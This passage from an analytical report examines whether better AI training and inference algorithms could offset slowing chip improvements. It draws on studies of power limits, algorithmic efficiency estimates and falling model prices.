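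Electricity is cheap compared with chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put energy at 2 to 6 per cent of the total cost. Getting enough power to one place is harder. Pilz and colleagues found that each year the power needs of leading machines doubled, even though performance per watt improved 1.34-fold. They projected that the largest machine would need 1 gigawatt in June 2027 and 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, in June 2030. The largest sites were already approaching a gigawatt in November 2026. Another three and a half years of annual doubling would take the largest site to about 11 gigawatts. If performance per watt stopped improving and speed kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would need about 25 gigawatts.

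Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's article on lead times estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years to build a data centre, two to three for a very large power plant and four to five for a new chip factory. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

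That estimate of the delay may be too long. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The same article projected Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Epoch AI still puts the usual construction time for a gigawatt site at about two years, so a developer who needs one in 2028 has to start in 2026.

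### How long more chips could replace faster ones

Existing sites leave some room for larger runs. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. A seven-month run on all of it at 40 per cent of peak speed would use about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest known training run, for the same company's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The larger run would use roughly 22 times as much, equivalent to slightly less than two years of growth at fivefold a year.

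Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a training run on that trend would need all of Colossus 2 by about mid-2027. A seven-month run on Hyperion's planned capacity could reach 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the trend's level around the start of 2028. Using a whole site for one run would also displace other work. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. Developers use much of the remaining capacity for experiments and for serving customers.

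More chips could therefore make up for a complete stall in compute per chip until about 2028. After that, if power at the largest site kept doubling each year and efficiency did not improve, compute for a run at a single site would also only double each year.

The power supply at a single site, and the time needed to build it, will probably limit the largest runs first. Memory is the tighter limit for the industry as a whole, but even a run that filled Colossus 2 would use at most a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts worldwide. A rich developer can outbid others for memory, but it cannot buy several gigawatts at a site without a power plant or grid connection to supply them. Developers can get around the single-site limit by spreading a run over several sites, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.5, and money would then become the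 main limit.

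## How fast AI training algorithms have improved

If electricity and money soon limit the number of chips in a training run, better algorithms will have to provide more of the growth in effective compute. Most researchers think training algorithms have improved faster than chips, but their central estimates run from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they count as an improvement and how they measure it.

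### Matching an old result with less compute

The most direct method is to pick an old result and find out how little compute newer methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each one did as well, then calculated

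training compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the full set of training images and half as many operations in each pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months over seven years, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same period.

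The result comes from real training runs, not extrapolation, but it depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had ended there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also let the size of the corrections shrink more smoothly when they trained the later networks, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

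The choice of target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that an easier or harder target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten. An old network can reach an easy target with only a little more compute than a newer one, so newer methods seem to save little. But if the target is so hard that the old network might never reach it with any amount of compute, the saving looks almost infinite.

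Researchers can also keep compute fixed and measure how much performance improves. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a test by Andrej Karpathy, who applied modern training techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He cut its errors by more than half without adding compute or data. The techniques themselves therefore help, but the test does not measure how much extra compute the 1989 methods would have needed to do as well.

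### Fitting a trend to many models

To avoid relying on one target, Erdil and Besiroglu collected published results for more than a hundred image recognition networks. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. At the nine-month rate, a network could match one from a year earlier that used about 2.5 times as much compute. The confidence interval corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.4-fold and 8-fold.

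Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in their 2024 paper. They started from a scaling law and added terms for the passage of time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and most versions of the formula set it to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. With the two exponential terms, the loss can fall over time even if the number of parameters and the amount of data stay the same.

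The number of parameters needed for a given loss halves every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and the amount of data halves every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

Here T is a halving time. If the required number of parameters halved every 24 months and the required amount of data halved every 12 months, the required compute would halve every 8 months.

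Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of training methods doubles every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The conference version of the paper, published later in 2024, gave a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months, or roughly 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues' best-known estimate is a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, although Gundlach and colleagues and others quote it for 2012 to 2023. The estimate is sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, halving the compute needed every 8.4 months gives a gain of only about 7,400-fold, while a 22,000-fold gain requires halving it every 7.5 months. The estimate is also an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues warned that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

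### What the fitted trends can miss

In these fitted trends, algorithmic progress is any improvement that compute and data don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more capital or labour. If the formula underestimates the contribution of compute or data, it overestimates algorithmic progress.

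*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes one way that Ho and colleagues' formula can misestimate algorithmic progress. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality some have better methods than others, and they know this when they decide how much compute and data to use. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the formula will attribute some of the effect of their methods to data and underestimate algorithmic progress. In a simulation of this case, a true rate of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent. But developers with excellent methods might use less data because they can beat their rivals without more, and the formula will then overestimate progress. In a simulation of that case, the same true rate appeared as 93 per cent.

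Whitfill found a hint that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress is too high. In experiments that keep the training method fixed, β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress in using data as b/β, so a β nine times too small would make that rate nine times too high. Applying this correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Methods would then improve by only about 12 per cent a year, more slowly than chips.

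The correction is probably too large. Whitfill called it a first-pass estimate and noted that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the size of the models in their data. Direct comparisons also point to faster progress than the correction implies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review, compares GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the company's much newer gpt-oss-20b. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The review calculates from this that methods improved two- to fivefold a year. Whitfill's argument is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 8.4 months, but it gives little reason to think that algorithms have hardly improved.

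### Estimates from newer models

Language models have improved so much that many older tests can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

score = σ(s × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent, and s sets how steeply it rises on a particular benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models' capability scores are therefore comparable even if the models never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

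They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + q

Here k measures how much compute helps, and q measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so differences in method should not distort k. The yearly gain from better methods is e^(Δq/k), where Δq is the yearly rise in q among the most capable models.

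| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in q | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

Averaging k over the three families gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is so wide partly because k appears in an exponent. If q rises by its central estimate of 0.297 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a 4.4-fold gain and a k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold gain. Ho, Denain and their co-authors were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to ninefold a year.

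The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives an even higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of performance falls. For each of a dozen levels on a combined test score, MIRI listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them to see how fast the compute requirement fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was 57-fold.

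The slopes of the individual lines varied much more than the headline suggests, from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and some lines rested on only two models. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. Removing both left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average to 44-fold, so those two models don't explain most of the gain. MIRI's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lay between 2 and 200.

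The best guess in Epoch AI's review is that training algorithms improve 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. This covers all training, including what developers do after a language model has learned to predict text. The supporting data are limited because developers publish little about how much compute those later stages use.

Other papers from 2026 mostly repeat older measurements, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range of 2- to 6-fold from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the halving time of 8.4 months, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold that includes MIRI's estimate.

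*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how better models affect people's work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, some without AI and some with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress reduced the time tasks took by 8 per cent. Merali attributed 56 per cent of this improvement to more training compute and 44 per cent to algorithmic progress.

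Converting this result into an equivalent increase in compute makes it roughly comparable with the others. Merali found that ten times as much training compute cut the time by 6.3 per cent, so on a logarithmic scale, 44 per cent of the yearly improvement equals about a 3.7-fold increase in compute. The conversion is crude, because Merali estimated the effect of compute without separating it from the effect of a model's age. A later release date also reflects anything that improved over time, including data. Still, the experiment used realistic work instead of benchmark questions, and its rate is close to the lower estimates.

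### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's rate describes how quickly developers can catch up with an existing model. But if chips stop improving, a forecaster needs to know how quickly better methods can produce models more capable than any before them. Catching up is often easier, because a developer who sees a rival succeed knows that the goal is possible and may know something about how the rival reached it.

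The developer can also use the existing model as a teacher through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. This gain of more than 30-fold excludes the compute that trained the teacher. Because distillation needs a capable teacher, it helps much less in producing the first model at a new level of capability.

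For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled. MIRI includes them, which makes sense for a study of how quickly AI capabilities spread. But MIRI's 16- to 60-fold range is a poor measure of how far algorithms could replace chips at the frontier.

Better data cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether newer models needed less data because of better methods or better data. In its review, Epoch AI suspects that better data account for much of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their architectures are too similar to make that plausible. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic data written by other models.

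Choosing better data is a method, so it counts as algorithmic progress. Paying experts to write new training examples is closer to buying another input. To keep improving data this way, a developer may need a larger budget each year, just as getting more compute requires buying more chips.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute per question. A study that counts only training compute includes the improvement in answers but omits the extra compute used to produce them. MIRI checked its trend by comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and produces much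 more text, which makes it more expensive to run despite its smaller size.

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate avoids most of these problems because it covers only the initial training on text and measures how well models predict words. But it misses the gains from reasoning, the main recent source of improvement. The newer estimates include some of those gains, but developers have also become better at preparing models for particular benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is. This evidence suggests a rate of three- to tenfold a year at the frontier, with stronger support for the lower half of that range.

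### What the main innovations do

An LSTM keeps a summary of fixed size as it reads, so it must finish one word before it starts the next. A transformer avoids this with a calculation called attention:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) × V

The model turns each word into three lists of numbers, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. It compares a word's row in Q with the rows in K to score how relevant the other words are to its meaning. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of each row in Q and K, to keep them from becoming too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average the rows of V. In "the river burst its banks", a large weight on "river" helps the model interpret "banks" correctly. During training, a GPU can do this for all the words at once because the calculation consists mainly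 of matrix multiplications.

Developers also learned to divide compute better between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. This approach is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

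In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of the many parts of the network called experts. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters but uses only 20 billion for each token. Training then takes about 120 billion operations per token, instead of the 600 billion needed if every token used all the parameters. The gain is less than fivefold, because the model usually performs worse than one that uses all 100 billion parameters for each token.

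Optimisers are the rules for correcting parameters during training. The simplest rule changes every parameter in proportion to its effect on the current error. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also tracks recent corrections to each parameter. It makes relatively large changes where those corrections have mostly gone in the same direction and smaller ones where they keep changing direction, so training needs fewer steps.

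Data selection helps a model learn more from each token. Developers remove duplicates and spam, then adjust the mixture, for example by including more mathematics or computer code. Text that repeats what the model has already learned takes just as much compute to train on but improves the model less.

To train a model to reason, developers give it many problems, often in mathematics or programming, whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns to work through a problem at length and correct some of its own mistakes.

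| Innovation | Estimated compute-equivalent gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3–46×) | Ho and colleagues |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2–4× | Ho and colleagues |
| Mixture of experts | 2× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Better optimisers | Less than 2× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Data selection | Up to 3×, highly uncertain | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training to reason | About 10× on some science and mathematics tests | Epoch AI |

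These gains come from different tests and different amounts of compute, so multiplying them would not give a reliable total. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of them also grow with the size of the training run. In the table, a few large changes seem to matter more than many small ones. The transformer alone equaled about two years of progress at the 2024 paper's rate of 2.7-fold a year. Seemingly steady growth may therefore depend on someone making another large discovery every few years.

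### Algorithms compared with chips

Ho and colleagues' data allow a comparison from 2014 to 2023. The table applies each yearly rate over those nine years, although the chip studies cover somewhat different periods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the rate for compute per dollar, which is an average over six decades.

| Source of improvement | Gain per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, central estimate | 2.7× | 7,400× |
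| Algorithms, slow end of the first 95% interval | 1.8× | 190× |
| 16-bit chip speed, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.62× | 77× |
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 38× |
| 16-bit chip speed, Rahman | 1.36× | 16× |
| Algorithms, with Whitfill's first-pass correction | 1.12× | 2.7× |

Algorithms improved faster than chips on every estimate except the corrected one. At the central rate, algorithms contributed about twice as much as chips on a logarithmic scale, even using the faster chip trend from Del Sozzo and colleagues. If the newer estimates of around sixfold improvement a year are right, their contribution has since grown.

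Premise 3 requires that there is still room for progress, which a high rate in the past does not prove. However, the trend shows no sign of saturation. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020, and found it was usually slightly faster afterwards. Only the difference around 2017 was large, and their data could not rule out smaller changes. Epoch AI's review adds that models improved in the year before it was published, although training compute grew little, and attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

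Some of the gains are hard to repeat because developers can fix a poor balance between parameters and training data, or remove a given duplicate from that data, only once. Past progress also took increasing effort. Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think this growth was probably important for keeping up the pace of progress.

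Premise 3 probably holds for algorithms for the next several years. They are not close to any known limit, the record shows no slowdown, and developers got another large improvement by training models to reason. The premise would be much weaker if Whitfill's full correction is right, because algorithms would then have contributed less than chips all along.

Current measurements are too imprecise to show whether algorithmic progress could also speed up enough to replace chip gains. If compute per chip, which grows 1.41-fold a year, stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve 3.8-fold a year to compensate if they now improve 2.7-fold, or 8.5-fold if they now improve sixfold. Both increases are well within the uncertainty of the estimates, so researchers might not know for years whether progress had sped up.

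## Chips and software in the cost of running models

The cost of running trained models gives a second way to compare the contributions of software and chips. Developers publish their prices per token, and researchers can count the tokens a model needs to finish a test. If the price of reaching a given score falls faster than the price of computation, something besides hardware must have changed.

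### What remains after cheaper hardware

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 using archived copies of a price-comparison site. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, AIME has competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix faults in real software. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. For each test they fitted

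log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so a rise from 73 to 88 per cent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 73. The price of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a careful buyer would ignore it.

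| Test | Models | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | After adjusting for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.7× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6× | 2.2–9.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME | All | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 8.2× |
| AIME | Open-weight | 4.7× | 1.9–11.3× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× | 3.3× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the total fall as five- to tenfold a year. Part of this may come from companies accepting smaller profits as they compete. To remove this effect, they looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Several companies can sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. They then divided the yearly fall for these models by 1.43, because Rahman had found that a given amount of computation became about 30 per cent cheaper each year. The result is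 a roughly threefold fall a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

The estimate depends on which models are included. With every open model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware prices fell. The paper suggests that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. The rate also varied with the score. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the best group of models and 1.7-fold for the weakest.

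The hardware adjustment may also be too small. By Epoch AI's figures, price-performance roughly doubled each year during the switch to Blackwell chips. Dividing by 2 instead of 1.43 lowers the remainder on GPQA Diamond from 3.2-fold to 2.3-fold. However, companies that rent out open models may have kept older chips for much of this period, so the right figure could lie in between.

Other studies find that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen at a similar or faster rate. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question with a model that scores at least 81.25 per cent has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That estimate does not separate the effects of hardware and software.

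### Where the savings come from

A model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses from memory. The chip does only one or two operations per byte it reads, far fewer than the 295 an H100 needs to reach its peak speed, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC.

A model with 20 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 40 gigabytes. To generate one token for a single user, an H100 needs about 12 milliseconds to read the parameters and only 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The user therefore gets at most 84 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

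Batching uses this idle time by reading the parameters once and applying them to many users' requests. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares this to a bus carrying several passengers on one trip. With 64 requests, the chip in the example could produce about 5,400 tokens a second for almost the same cost. Batching stops helping at around 295 requests, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Larger batches also tend to slow service for each user, so companies have to choose between cheap tokens and fast ones, as Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains.

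Developers can also reduce the amount of data the chip has to read. They can distil a large model into a smaller one, or use quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the reading time to about a quarter. Mixture-of-experts models also read fewer parameters per token, but the system still has to keep all of them in memory. Because different users' tokens need different experts, these models are most economical when many people use them at once. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models gave the best value among stronger open models, while ordinary small models remained cheaper at the lowest scores.

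Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one reading of the parameters. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once. It accepts them up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If each guess has the same independent chance a of being right, and the small model guesses k tokens, the average yield is

tokens per check = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

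If the large model checks four guessed tokens at a time and each has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted, it produces an average of 3.4 tokens per check instead of one. If making the guesses adds 20 per cent to the time, the speedup is 2.8-fold. The method can leave the quality of the answers unchanged, but it helps much less when a large batch already keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. Multiplying its gain by the gain from batching would therefore count some of the same idle time twice.

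Faster attention code also reduces memory traffic. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each of the many attention calculations in a model produces about 17 million relevance scores. Older code wrote these scores to the chip's main memory and read them back. Newer code works through the text in blocks that fit in fast memory, as in the earlier matrix example, and never stores the full table of scores.

Once a chip has calculated a token's rows in K and V, it can keep them in the KV cache instead of calculating them again. Caching matters most for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, because each step adds a little to a long history. In the coding sessions that Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* uses to test hardware, the history grows beyond 100,000 tokens, but the chip processes only the new tokens at each step.

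Caching can save a lot of money. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cached tokens made up 90 per cent of all tokens in one set of coding runs but only 27 per cent of the bill. Each cost about a tenth as much as a new input token, and without that discount the runs would have cost 3.4 times as much. But long histories fill the chip's memory, and SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory or disks.

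Software engineers can introduce many of these improvements on existing chips. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) contrasts the yearly jumps from new hardware with software that gets faster every day. But some of the gains come only from removing waste, so they will run out. Distillation and better training have more room for gains because they increase how much a model of a given size can do.

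### Power, energy and a misleading threefold gain

Prices include profits, so a physical measurement is a useful check. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy and power draw of small models on about a million questions, mostly real chat requests and reasoning problems. The models had at most 20 billion parameters active for each token. From 2023 to 2025, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, which the paper splits into 3.1-fold from better models and 1.7-fold from better hardware.

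Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own threefold estimate, but it covers two years, which makes it about 1.8-fold a year. The gain is also a rise in the share of questions on which small models matched or beat frontier models, from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent. It does not measure how much less computation a newer model needs for the same result. Because that share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it could rise only another 1.4-fold, however much cheaper the models became.

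The hardware share depends just as much on the unit. A watt measures how fast a chip uses energy, so accuracy per watt does not reflect how quickly the chip finishes. The total gain per joule was 18-fold, with the same 3.1-fold from models but 5.9-fold from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, models account for 68 per cent of the gain per watt but only 39 per cent of the gain per joule. Energy per answer is closer to what an operator pays for, and by that measure chips contributed more than models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one question at a time, so their figures exclude any gains from batching.

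### Hardware gains that peak speed misses

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of peak compute therefore rose about 1.8-fold. Software improvements don't explain this increase, because the calculation leaves them out.

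Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Each request has a history of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens. The estimate depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and bandwidth of its memory, its links to other chips and the number formats it supports. It does not account for how mature the software is.

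Blackwell chips made up about 73 per cent of agent capacity by mid-2026, but only 50 per cent of peak compute. On the index, one GB300 equals eight H200s, the previous generation, although its advantage in 8-bit speed is much smaller. These figures are theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked them with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted speed. The gain from switching to Blackwell was also unusually large. The next step, to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, brings a gain of only about 2.2-fold per GPU on the index.

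This makes the threefold software estimate seem less certain. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the falling price of peak operations, but not for improvements in memory or links. If those improvements had also added 1.8-fold a year in their period, the remainder for open models on GPQA Diamond would fall from 3.2-fold to about 1.8-fold. That correction is probably too large, since Blackwell came into wide use late in their period and GPQA questions need much less memory than an agent's long history. Still, better hardware probably accounts for some of the apparent software gains in the price data.

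Software and hardware gains can also be hard to separate because engineers design them together. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. It attributes the gain to fast links among 72 GPUs, software that spreads a model's experts across them, and code for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The software depends on the links and on circuits built for these number formats, so installing it on older chips would not give the full gain.

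### Why bills can rise while prices fall

Although reaching a fixed score gets cheaper each year, reaching the best available score gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The newest models are often larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. In the example they give, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a small improvement requires 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times more.

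Some of the progress on tests came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant, GPQA Diamond scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and coding, where the frontier improved 12 to 14 per cent faster than the best-value models at a constant price.

A newer model can cost less to run even when each token costs more, because it may need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only threefold, which is still a rate of about fivefold a year. An index of token prices would not capture this saving.

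*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds much slower progress in token prices. Its main index estimates how the price of a given level of capability changed across all models on sale, not just the cheapest. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold. Other reasonable methods give falls of 29 to 59 per cent. Dividing the main estimate by Rahman's 1.43 leaves less than 1.2-fold a year for software and everything else. All of the fall came in 2025, mostly when cheap new models such as GPT-5 nano appeared.

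Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model needed. The answer changes direction with the method and the months covered:

| Months | Method | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | One fit to all months | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Rolling 7-month fits | +120% | −15% to +475% |
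| March to July 2026 | Rolling 13-month fits | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result he had reported in an earlier version. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate. His results therefore neither confirm nor refute a fast fall in the lowest price of a task, though they are a better reason to doubt that typical customers have seen such a fall.

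### If chips stopped getting cheaper

In Gundlach and colleagues' figures for open models on GPQA Diamond, software accounts for 77 per cent of the fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. If hardware prices had stayed constant, the price of achieving a given score would have fallen 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, and a tenfold fall would have taken two years instead of one and a half. If software actually contributed only 1.8-fold a year, a tenfold fall at constant hardware prices would have taken almost four years.

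Even the lower rate supports the weak conclusion for abilities that models already have. It provides less evidence about the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to distil. Cheaper inference also helps there, since software that doubles the number of tokens each chip produces lets a developer generate twice as many attempted answers when training a model to reason.

The strong conclusion holds only if software savings rise to 4.6-fold a year, from 3.2-fold or, if the lower estimate is right, 1.8-fold. The price data cannot show whether that would happen, because hardware kept getting cheaper throughout the period.

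## Whether algorithmic gains need growing compute

Better algorithms can replace faster chips only if they keep improving when compute grows more slowly. Slower growth could limit the gains from scale-dependent improvements, which save more only if developers make their training runs larger. It could also make new methods harder to find, since researchers may need large experiments to discover them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats training compute and experimental compute as separate possible bottlenecks, and a method may be limited by only one of them. The transformer, for example, came out of small experiments, but its biggest savings came in very large training runs.

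### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation.

| Newer part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
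| AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser | The simplest optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer schedule for the size of corrections | Older schedules | Less than 1.05× |

Normalisation rescales the numbers passed between layers to keep them from growing or shrinking too much. Position encoding adds information about word order. An activation function transforms the output of a matrix multiplication nonlinearly, so that several layers can represent functions that a single layer could not.

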